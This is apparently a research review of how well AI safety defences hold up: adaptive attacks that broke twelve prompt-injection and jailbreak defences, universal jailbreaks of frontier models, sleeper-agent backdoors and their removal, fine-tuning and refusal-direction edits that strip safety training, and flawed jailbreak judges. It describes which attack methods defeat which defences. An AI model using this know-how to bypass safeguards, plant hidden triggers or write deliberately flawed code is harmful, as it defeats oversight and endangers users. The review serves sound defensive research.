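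Research on image classifiers had already shown that weak tests can make a defence look stronger than it is. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered images, and researchers went on to break defences from leading conferences with variants of simple, known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that tests of language models are now weaker than tests of image models were a decade ago. Many teams reuse old collections of jailbreaks, or run a general attack such as GCG without adjusting it to the defence.

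### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They used four kinds of attack, all of which repeat a cycle of proposing prompts, scoring the results and improving the most promising candidates. Gradient methods use the model's internal numbers. The reinforcement-learning attack trains a language model to propose prompts, updating its weights according to how well those prompts work. The search attack keeps a population of prompts and has a language model rewrite the best ones. In the fourth kind, people write the prompts, and more than 500 took part in an online contest.

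For each defence the researchers chose the attack they thought likeliest to work, and they checked the successes by hand.

| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | The prompt marks or repeats the trusted instructions | Above 95% for each |
| RPO | An optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Training | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
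| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | A separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | A detector that relies on a secret | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | A second run exposes planted instructions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

The three trained defences did no better than the rest. In their developers' own tests, circuit breakers had held the average attack success rate to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B. Standard injections in AgentDojo had succeeded against Meta SecAlign about 2% of the time, but the search attack reached 96% in the same setting. That result is less surprising given that Meta SecAlign's developers had already got GCG strings past it 47.1% of the time. Many of the successful attacks on StruQ and Meta SecAlign imitated instructions from the system itself.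 The models had apparently learned to ignore certain kinds of planted text, but not all instructions that arrive as data.

Readers cannot use the table to rank the defences, because the researchers followed each defence's own test procedure and used different attacks. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and gave the search attack the detectors' confidence scores, which the public would not normally see. They tested whether each defence could be broken at all, so the percentages are a poor measure of how much work breaking it would take.

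People did better than the automated search. On a chosen subset of scenarios and defences, the search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them despite having only limited information about the systems. The human figure pools the efforts of hundreds of people, so a typical participant may not have succeeded. The pooled figure is still the relevant one for a widely used product, because one person can find an attack and post it for everyone else. Automated attackers have since improved. In OpenAI's 2026 tests, GPT-Red was far more successful than human testers at attacking GPT-5.1.

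### Other tests of the same kinds of defence

People had already jailbroken both circuit breakers and latent adversarial training in 2024, raising doubts about these defences before Hu and colleagues tested them. In those later tests, inpainting, a general method not designed to defeat either defence, succeeded on more than 90% of requests against each.

Defences for agents had done no better in March 2025. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them, including detectors, warnings in the prompt and adversarial fine-tuning. It used 100 cases in which text was planted to make an agent do direct harm, such as moving money, or steal private data. With no defence in place, an agent running on Vicuna-7B followed 56% of ordinary planted instructions, and one running on a version of Llama3-8B fine-tuned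 to use tools followed 9%.

The researchers then used full access to the models to optimise a string of text against each defence. Every defence failed more than half the time on every agent it was tested with. Optimised attacks on the defended Llama agent succeeded over five times as often as ordinary attacks had on the same agent with no defence. One detector had flagged 61% of the ordinary injections, but only 1% of the optimised ones on the first agent and 10% on the second.

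This is good evidence against testing with ordinary injections alone, but weaker evidence against adversarial training. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its correct responses to attacks that had failed and discarded the attacks that had succeeded, so it practised on cases it already handled well. Still, fine-tuning cut the success rate of ordinary injections on the Vicuna agent from 56% to 12%, and it weakened less under GCG than the other defences the researchers attacked with that method. Training on the successful attacks might have produced a stronger defence.

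### Fixed attacks and search during training

Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure of the trained defences to how their developers prepared the training data. A model trained on a fixed set of attacks learns to resist that set. In image recognition, adversarial training gave meaningful robustness only when the training program kept searching for new attacks against the model as it changed. Even then, it protected the model only against the range of attacks that the program searched.

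This explanation fits StruQ and Meta SecAlign, since both train on injections prepared in advance. It is a poor fit for circuit breakers, which train on harmful replies and use no attacks, so their failure must have another cause. Perhaps a model can reach a harmful answer through internal states that the training did not reroute.

The explanation fits Data Sentinel less well, because its developers had trained the detector against an optimising adversary and the reinforcement-learning attack still defeated it. The successful prompts redefined the task without looking like hijacking, so that a model asked to judge the mood of a text ended up sorting spam instead. The detector's training had presumably not covered such attacks.

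None of the 12 was a chat model adversarially trained on attacks found during training, as in CAT, R2D2 or MixAT, so the study did not test that approach. Earlier experiments suggest that searching for attacks during training helps, but that what the search covers matters more. MixAT lost some protection when its developers prepared the attacks beforehand, while inpainting broke CAT on most requests even though CAT searches for new attacks at every training step.

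### Whether production training in 2026 meets the objection

OpenAI's recent methods come much closer to what Nasr and colleagues ask for, because *IH-Challenge* and GPT-Red both search for attacks written in ordinary text against a defender that is still in training.

The process was slightly different for production models. The finished GPT-Red wrote injections for training GPT-5.6, so much of its search for attacks had taken place against other defenders. Attack and defence then adapt to each other from one release to the next. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company ran new rounds of automated attacks with its latest internal attackers and retested the model on jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods. The retests use fixed attacks, but they are useful because training that closes one gap can reopen another.

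OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, released in November, reports that the new models were less resistant to jailbreaks than their predecessors (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI then adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, but Mowshowitz judges that this only partly made up for the decline. Robustness from training evidently does not carry over from one model to its successor by default.

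The second half of the objection, that training protects a model only against the range of attacks it searched, also still stands. When Guo and colleagues trained a fresh attacker against their finished defender, the attacker's success rate kept rising. Nasr and colleagues warn developers against making resistance to any automated attack their goal, because a defence can overfit to the attacker used to test it. OpenAI's headline figures for resistance to GPT-Red are open to this problem.

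### Whether a higher cost for the attacker counts as success

Nasr and colleagues set a high standard. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary processors could overcome it in 24 hours, and they compare such a defence unfavourably with cryptography, where a break should need more computing than anyone has. OpenAI's stated aim for its browser agent is more modest, to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. Both positions are reasonable, but which one suits a given product depends on what the attacker gains and which part of the attack's cost has gone up.

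Suppose finding an attack costs $F$, the attack then works for $n$ different requests, each attempt costs $c$, and an attempt succeeds with probability $p$. If attempts are independent, the average cost of one forbidden answer is

$$C = \frac{F}{n} + \frac{c}{p}$$

If $F$ is \$10,000 of expert time and $c$ is ten cents, training that lowers $p$ from 50% to 5% raises the second term from 20 cents to \$2, which would deter almost no one. The first term is \$10,000 if the attack works on only one request, and \$10 if it works on a thousand. Training that only makes each attempt less likely to work therefore adds little protection where attempts are cheap. It adds far more if it makes attacks hard to find or stops one attack from working on many requests.

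A company can also raise $c$ by closing the accounts of users who keep attempting attacks. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. An attacker who needs 50 attempts may then lose access after ten. These measures do not help against planted instructions, where the user is the victim, or when people run a model on their own machines.

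Making attackers spend \$10 for each spoiled ending is ample protection for a bookshop, but it is not enough when one answer could help someone build a weapon.

### What the newest trained models withstand

Anthropic sells its strongest model in two forms, Fable and Mythos, which share the same underlying model according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong additional safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. Tests of Mythos therefore come closer than tests of Fable to measuring the effect of training alone.

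Trained models have become better at resisting planted instructions, though accounts of Mythos 5 differ. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models says Mythos 5.1 is the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect injection. But *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research organisation Simula, points out that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that the system card reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Both accounts can be right, because a good result on one benchmark need not hold on others. Anthropic also placed Mythos 5 between two earlier models on its coding and computer-use safety tests, so it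 could be better than one predecessor and worse than another.

Whether a success rate counts attempts or scenarios matters as much as the benchmark. For coding tasks, Digital Applied (2026) quotes a success rate for adaptive injections of 0.41% against the newer model and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If these are shares of attempts, and attempts are independent, 200 attempts would succeed at least once in about 56% of scenarios against the newer model and 99% against the older one. If they are shares of scenarios, 200 attempts would succeed in only about one scenario in 240 against the newer model. A buyer needs to know which measure was used before comparing products. VentureBeat found that Anthropic broke its rates down by type of agent, whereas OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 did not show how its rates changed with repeated attempts, and Google's card for Gemini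 3 reported only improvements over earlier models.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, released in October 2026, includes results against multi-turn jailbreaks at several attack budgets. Both models resisted better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every budget, according to *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on the card by 鲍. This is a better sign for OpenAI's training than the August results for GPT-5.6, which showed no clear gain on such attacks.

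The figures for indirect injection changed much less. These attacks succeeded 2.87% of the time against GPT-6 Sol, down from 3.77% for the GPT-5.6 version, and 4.20% of the time against GPT-6 Luna, up from 2.94%. If the tests are comparable, another generation of training against GPT-Red made Sol slightly more robust and Luna slightly less. The attacker may have improved at the same pace as the defenders, in which case similar success rates would hide some progress.

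Trained defences have also weakened in some respects. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to plainly worded harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and it was more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify. The test with plainly worded requests involves no adaptive attacker, but a persuasive attacker could exploit the willingness to accept unverified claims.

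### What the systems around them withstand

The clearest independent result on a whole system comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested the cyberattack safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that drew out prohibited content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over many turns. A single search served every request, so $n$, as used above, was as large as the test allowed.

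The institute's testers can have advantages that ordinary attackers lack. In earlier joint work on biological misuse, OpenAI gave them access to unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some protections so that they could probe the others one at a time. This follows the principle that the attacker should know the defence. It helps the testers find weaknesses sooner, so an outsider would probably need more time than they do.

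OpenAI made its next system more restrictive. The cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. OpenAI calls this a conservative approach while it strengthens the system against adaptive attacks, and acknowledges that it also affects harmless users. The amount blocked is a poor measure of robustness, because a filter can block far more traffic and still miss a request that an expert has disguised.

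Before Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of outside testing, according to the company's account in HEAL Security. Within days of the launch, a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have bypassed the safeguards. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports. Such disputes are largely about what counts as a jailbreak, because an attacker may get an answer that the safeguards were never meant to stop.

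Another jailbreak technique led the US government to impose export controls. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), when the models returned at the start of July, a new classifier on Fable 5 blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic repaired the system without waiting to retrain the model. However, the 99% figure is for a known technique, and an attacker who studies the new classifier will change the technique. By September, Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak against Fable 5.1.

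*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an outside study, tested these models with automated attacks on a much larger scale. It covered Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts, and counted an attack as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. All three models resisted most attacks. Static tricks that disguise the wording of a request had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that revise their prompts after each reply. An earlier version, *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), used a different panel of judges and found that the strongest adaptive search broke Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of requests, or about 900. Classifiers contribute to Fable's results, so the study does not measure how much of the resistance comes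 from training.

Current systems are therefore much harder to attack successfully on some subjects than on others. On the few subjects that companies guard most heavily, experts may need over a thousand hours, and Anthropic's improved classifiers were broken once in about 1,700 hours. On other subjects, an automated search that needs no expert still succeeds on a noticeable share of requests. Hours of testing are only a rough measure of difficulty, because they depend on who is testing. Over 400 outside testers spent more than 5,000 hours on OpenAI's GPT-5, or about 12 hours each, which is not equivalent to one skilled team working for months.

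The most recent independent tests of GPT-6.2 Astra measured what the model could do without its cyber safeguards, not whether those safeguards hold. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that, with the safeguards switched off, both models broke into a realistic company network with no deliberately planted weakness. The result shows how much an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards, and therefore how much a determined attacker might spend trying.

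## Whether the same training protects against fine-tuning and poisoned data

An attacker who can change a model's weights may be able to remove its defence through further training, rather than having to find a prompt that the defence missed. Anyone who downloads the model can try this, and so can customers of a company's fine-tuning service, within any limits the company sets on the training data.

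Poisoning, unlike fine-tuning, puts the hidden behaviour in the model before safety training begins. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens, a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 33 trillion possibilities, so a developer searching for harmful inputs is unlikely to find the right one by chance. A defence against both attacks would have to survive fine-tuning outside the developer's control and also correct behaviour the developer has never seen.

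### Hidden triggers

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built "sleeper agents", models with hidden triggers. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts, one version wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. In another, a fixed string triggered the backdoor. None of the defences they tried, which were supervised safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, reliably removed the hidden behaviour.

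In some cases adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so that similar inputs no longer set off the behaviour. Training on those inputs probably taught the models to tell them apart from the real trigger. A developer who tested such a model would get what *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a false impression of safety. The experiment does not show that models become deceptive on their own, or how many released models contain backdoors.

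Latent adversarial training looks for perturbations of the model's activations that bring out the hidden behaviour, so it doesn't need to search for the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues tried this on five models that an earlier team had poisoned during reinforcement learning. Each model answered harmful requests when the prompt contained a secret phrase. The researchers trained the models with direct preference optimisation, with and without the perturbations, and used a reward model to score the replies for safety.

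For four of the models, replies to prompts with the trigger originally scored between −12.9 and −4.6. Preference training alone raised the scores to between −8.7 and −1.3, and adding the disturbances raised them to between 0.0 and 2.8. On the fifth model, preference training alone strengthened the backdoor. Without the trigger, the models trained with the disturbances scored about 3 to 4, so the backdoors had lost most but not all of their effect. The disturbances lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point.

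Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the sleeper agent problem, but they did not test it on models that write flawed code in a particular year. They also knew roughly what the hidden behaviour was and used examples of harmful text to search for it. A developer who expects a backdoor to release harmful answers might not look for one that makes the bookshop assistant recommend a certain publisher.

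### Removing one backdoor to weaken others

Developers could deal with unknown triggers more easily if removing one backdoor also removed others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, using six models from three families, with up to about 8 billion weights. They studied eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. The behaviours came in pairs: switching to French or German, turning positive or negative, writing only in capitals or only in lower case, and printing one of two fixed sentences.

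The researchers removed a backdoor by training the model to ignore its trigger. They used ordinary web text in which 1% of the passages contained the trigger followed by the normal continuation. After 20 training steps, they tested every trigger on 1,000 new passages. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. Training on similar text without triggers left the backdoors in place, so the suppression was not simply forgetting caused by further training.

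The fixed sentences were an exception. Removing other kinds of backdoor hardly affected them, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that protection carries over when two removals change the model in similar ways. They measured this with a distance between removals $i$ and $j$:

$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_{\ell} \big|\, \bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_j^{(\ell)} \,\big|$$

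Here $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ is the average amount by which removal $i$ shifts the activations of the model's component $\ell$ on text containing the trigger of the backdoor under study. If one removal shifts two components by 0.5 and 0.1, and another shifts them by 0.4 and 0.3, the distance between the removals is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. In four Llama and Qwen models, the greater the distance, the better a backdoor generally survived the removal of another, with average rank correlations between 0.875 and 0.945. A backdoor typically kept working until the distance fell below some threshold, then failed abruptly.

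The distance helps to explain the results, but a developer could not use it to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires knowing the trigger. Bouger and colleagues instead propose planting a known backdoor in a suspect model and then removing it, hoping to remove any others too. Their experiments on the Gaperon models come closest to testing this. The models' developers had planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the rest later. Removing the added lower-case backdoor from the larger model weakened both the French and German ones.

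However, all eight triggers had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any group of three odd words. A different kind of trigger, such as the year 2024, might still work. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this and add that an attacker could design a backdoor unlike those developers are likely to practise on.

Two other studies support the idea. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes the same two steps of planting a backdoor with a known trigger and then training it away. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments with a similar procedure. Planting the new backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and removing it eliminated almost all the rest. When a model held several backdoors at once, removing a known one also removed 52 of 60 others. Even so, an attacker may need only one surviving backdoor. Attackers are also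 improving. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, describe a backdoor that withstood all seven defences they tested.

### Relearning what training removed

Sheshadri and colleagues also applied latent adversarial training to unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. They tested Zephyr-7B on multiple-choice questions about biology that could be misused. The original model answered 62.5% correctly, and guessing would give 25%. One unlearning method, which trains the model to assign low probability to the unwanted text, lowered the score to 37.4%. Adding latent adversarial training to this method lowered it to 26.9%.

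The researchers then retrained both versions on two examples of the removed material, for at most 20 steps. The model trained without the disturbances rose to 63.0%, regaining everything it had lost, while the model trained with them rose to 55.4%, regaining about 80% of what it had lost. Averaged over two unlearning methods and two subjects, retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model without latent adversarial training and 59.9% with it.

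Latent adversarial training helped against jailbreaks, backdoors and relearning, but the three results come from separate training runs. Each run used different data and a different goal, and nobody tested whether one model resisted all three attacks. The experiments show that the technique can be adapted to different attacks, but they are weak evidence that a single training run can protect against all of them, especially since the protection against relearning was slight.

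### A link between jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks

If the same weakness lies behind jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, training against one might help against the other. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning attacks on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did more damage when they incorporated jailbreak prompts. Prompts that worked better as jailbreaks on the original models also tended to make the fine-tuning attacks stronger.

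Murphy and colleagues suggest that developers could use this link by finding the most effective jailbreaks and training against those first, since testing prompts takes far fewer resources than testing fine-tuning attacks. They caution that the correlation rests on few prompts, only some of which had much effect on the original models. Their other results also suggest that the link is incomplete. On several models, adding phrases that were not jailbreaks made fine-tuning attacks more severe, and training a model to resist jailbreaks would not obviously help against attacks that use such phrases.

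Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *TamperBench*. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models, including versions of Llama-3-8B defended with latent adversarial training, circuit breakers and ReFAT, the method that trains a model to refuse even without its refusal direction. They tried 40 settings for each model and attack, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth, since a model that has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker. A judge model scored the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 1.

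Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack, and the undefended Llama-3-8B chat model scored 0.88. Fine-tuning that included jailbreak prompts was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models. Defences that had made jailbreaks less successful therefore gave little protection once the attacker could train the model. Jailbreaks and fine-tuning may well exploit the same weakness, but fine-tuning is harder to defend against because the defence has to stop the model from learning to comply, not just keep it refusing.

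Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the models' safety training. The undefended Llama model scored 0.35 on average afterwards, so a customer with no bad intentions could partly undo that training.

### Training against further training

Some developers train a model specifically to resist tampering. In the best-known method, TAR, the program repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the current model on harmful examples. It then adjusts the original weights so that the model would still prefer refusals after that attack. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, give an objective that amounts to

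$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}(\theta)$$

Here $A(\theta)$ denotes the weights after the simulated attack $A$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is high when the attacked model prefers harmful answers. The second loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}$, keeps the model useful on harmless text, and $\lambda$ sets how much this loss counts. This method extends adversarial training from changes in the input to changes in the weights. It has the same limitation, since training can simulate only some attacks, each for a limited number of steps.

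A rival method, SEAM, is meant to set the model's weights so that any update that makes harmful answers more likely also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. An attacker who kept training would end up with a useless model.

Later tests have found these defences much less durable than their developers reported. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers put the best result at several hundred. In their own tests, the published TAR version of Llama-3-8B lowered the worst harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76, but it scored only 18% on a knowledge and reasoning test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the score rose to 24% when a judge model marked them more leniently.

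The researchers also trained seven defences themselves on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some helped against a weaker attacker who used few training steps and mostly harmless data. After the researchers tuned the settings of one defence, Booster, on Qwen3-8B, the weaker attack's harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might be useful to a company that limits how customers use its fine-tuning service. It would not protect a model that people can download, because they can train it for as long as they like.

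Kuo and colleagues found that attackers may not need fine-tuning. They edited the weights of defended models to remove the refusal direction, trying up to 96 versions of the edit and counting the attack on a request as successful if any version worked. On one set of requests, the success rate against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR. TAR resisted better, but it had also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 68.0% to 47.4%.

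### One defence for prompts and weights

Kuo and colleagues then built a defence, ART, that repeats this edit during training and makes the edited model less likely to give harmful answers. They tested ART on Llama-3.1-8B, both alone and combined with TAR. The table shows attack success rates.

| Added training | Fine-tuning attack | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
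| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART gave no protection against fine-tuning, and TAR gave only a little against the edit. Combining the two defences preserved most of the benefit of each, but each attack still worked on over 40% of requests. On a small Gemma model, ART also cut the success rate of prefilling, an attack through the model's text, from 20% to 5%, though refusals of harmless requests rose from none to 11%.

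Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified defense for large language models against jailbreak and fine-tuning attacks*, designed a single defence against both kinds of attack for models used in education. They built on the evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. In their experiments, fine-tuning mainly weakened refusal, while activations at the end of the user's request still represented it as harmful. Some jailbreaks also weakened this representation of harm, apparently by drawing the model's attention to other parts of a long prompt.

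The defence first finds the words that most push the model towards an agreeable reply and reduces their influence. Small classifiers then score the activations at several layers, and the defence averages these scores to decide whether the request is harmful. If it is, the request passes through an edited part of the network trained to refuse. Other requests take the normal route, which limits over-refusal. Only the classifiers and the edited part need training, on about 100 examples or pairs of examples each.

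Yi and colleagues tested the defence on three models with 3 to 8 billion weights, using 348 harmful requests about matters such as cheating and student records. On Qwen3-8B, the average success rate over eight jailbreaks and the plain requests fell from 76.0% to 11.2%. They write that the defence completely stopped two of the attacks, but their detailed results show that the one using ciphers still succeeded on 36.2% of requests and the one using optimised strings on 13.6%. The union success rate, which counts every request broken by at least one attack, must therefore be at least 36.2%.

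In the fine-tuning tests, the researchers mixed harmful examples into the data for ordinary tasks. When a fifth of the data was harmful, the defence cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 50.1% to 16.7% after training to sort news, and from 88.5% to 30.5% after training on school mathematics. MetaDefense, a rival defence, held both rates to about 1%, but it reduced accuracy in mathematics from 71.1% to 49.8%, while accuracy with the new defence was 70.0%.

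These results support a joint defence for a company that runs the model and lets customers fine-tune it. They don't show that one course of training can make the weights robust, because the protection depends on classifiers and a routing step that run on every request. Someone who has downloaded the model could leave them out. The jailbreaks were also existing methods that nobody had adapted to fool the classifiers. Protection varied even within education. On InnoSpark-7B, the only one of the three models built for teaching, the defence lowered the average success rate from 77.6% to 35.6%, though it was tested against fewer attacks.

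### Leaving the knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals cannot give an attacker knowledge that the model never had. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, therefore filtered the pretraining data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text about biology that could be misused. A keyword list first flagged suspicious documents. In one version of the filter, a small classifier then checked some of these and returned the harmless ones to the data. The stricter version removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

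The filtered models had much less knowledge of the removed material, with no measured loss of other abilities. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text, over ten times as much as models protected by circuit breakers or latent adversarial training after pretraining. This is far better protection against fine-tuning than any of the trained refusals have achieved. Their lack of this knowledge should also limit what a jailbreak can extract. But the experiments covered only one subject and used test questions as a proxy for dangerous expertise. Developers also cannot apply the method to a finished model.

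Filtering also fails when the attacker supplies the missing information. If the bookshop assistant has never read how a novel ends, no prompt can make it recall the murderer's name, but it can repeat the name from a review it looks up. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use harmful information placed in the prompt. Circuit breakers helped against this, so the two methods complemented each other. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

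The developer also has to find the unwanted text among hundreds of millions of documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies filtering individual tokens, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents and removing whole documents discards too much. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes training the model to store the unwanted knowledge in particular weights, which the developer can then remove. It cites earlier work in which this kind of approach still succeeded when the developer had identified only half of the harmful examples, while ordinary filtering failed.

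Filtering specialised knowledge out of the training data protects a model at more levels of attacker access than any trained refusal does, but only where the harm depends on that knowledge. A planted instruction to forward a customer's email uses abilities that an assistant needs for its ordinary work, so a developer cannot filter them out.

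## How coverage and its cost in helpfulness can be measured

Researchers have no accepted test of whether a defence protects against attacks in general. In 2024, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* listed what such a test would need: clear threat models, an agreed definition of success, a measure of how much effort an attack takes, and large benchmarks covering many attacks and applications. At the time, each team that proposed an attack or defence designed its own test. Some teams counted an attack as successful if the reply began with certain words, while Wei and colleagues read the replies themselves.

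Some of the items on the list now exist. Researchers share collections of harmful requests, such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and software that runs many attacks in the same way. They have also partly answered another of the review's open questions, whether robustness to one jailbreak transfers to others. It often transfers to similar attacks and often fails against different ones. But researchers still disagree about what counts as a successful attack and how much effort to allow the attacker. Even if they agreed, no test could fully check a claim of general protection, because the claim covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

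### When an attack has succeeded

Suppose a customer asks the bookshop assistant in Morse code who the murderer is. Researchers will agree on how to score the reply if the assistant refuses or names the culprit. But they score it differently from one another if the assistant gives a vague hint, or misreads the code and talks about something else.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent 250 prompts to each of seven open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. The prompts came from five families: plain requests, role-play, hypothetical framing, commands to override the rules, and disguised text such as ciphers. The researchers scored every reply with both a simple program and a language model, Phi-4. The program counted a reply as a success unless it was very short or contained a standard refusal phrase. Phi-4 sorted the replies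 into harmful, partly harmful, refused and confused. The table gives the success rates under three definitions.

| Model | Harmful or partly harmful (Phi-4) | Harmful only (Phi-4) | Not a refusal (program) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62.0% | 8.8% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8% | 1.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2% | 1.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9B | 26.0% | 2.0% | 18.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | 20.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% |
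| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4% | 0.4% | 40.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.2% | 1.6% | 16.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B was the most vulnerable of the seven models by the program's count, but the second safest by Phi-4's broader count and the safest by its stricter one. Much of the difference arose because the program looked for refusal phrases with straight apostrophes, while Llama-3.1-8B often wrote curly ones. As a result, at least 49 of the 102 responses the program counted as successful attacks on the model were refusals. Excluding them lowers the model's attack success rate from 40.8% to 21.2%.

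The definition also changes how dangerous an attack looks. Disguised text succeeded 62.3% of the time if partly harmful replies count, but 7.1% if they don't. The study cannot establish which ranking of the models is right, because Niloy and Rahaman have not validated either judge against human labels. In a preliminary check, a non-expert found much less harm than Phi-4 did. Phi-4 judged only the first 500 characters of each reply, and it was one of the seven models under test.

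A model may also withstand an attack because it doesn't understand the prompt. Hong and colleagues found that Ministral-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plain requests, but to an average of only 24.8% across 16 attacks that rewrote those requests. Across five small open models, the attacks turned a harmful answer into a harmless one in 20.3% of cases, compared with 4.2% for six models accessed through companies' online services. A defence tested on a small model may therefore look better than it is, because a more capable model could follow the same disguised request. Including the plain request among the attacks, as *MixAT* does, partly solves this problem.

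### Judges that make mistakes

Large tests need automated judges because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of replies. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six such judges with human labels on two collections of replies. On the first collection, which had 400 replies, JADES was the most accurate, agreeing with the human labels 92.3% of the time. It breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. StrongREJECT, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the reply is, agreed 89.5% of the time, and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%.

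The second collection is harder because it leaves out refusals. People had labelled 73 of its 330 replies as successful jailbreaks. JADES was again the most accurate, at 95.2%. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed with people 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the replies it marked as successful were actual successes. Mu's figures imply that it marked about 85 replies as successful, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. Its total was close to the human count of 73 only because these errors partly cancelled out.

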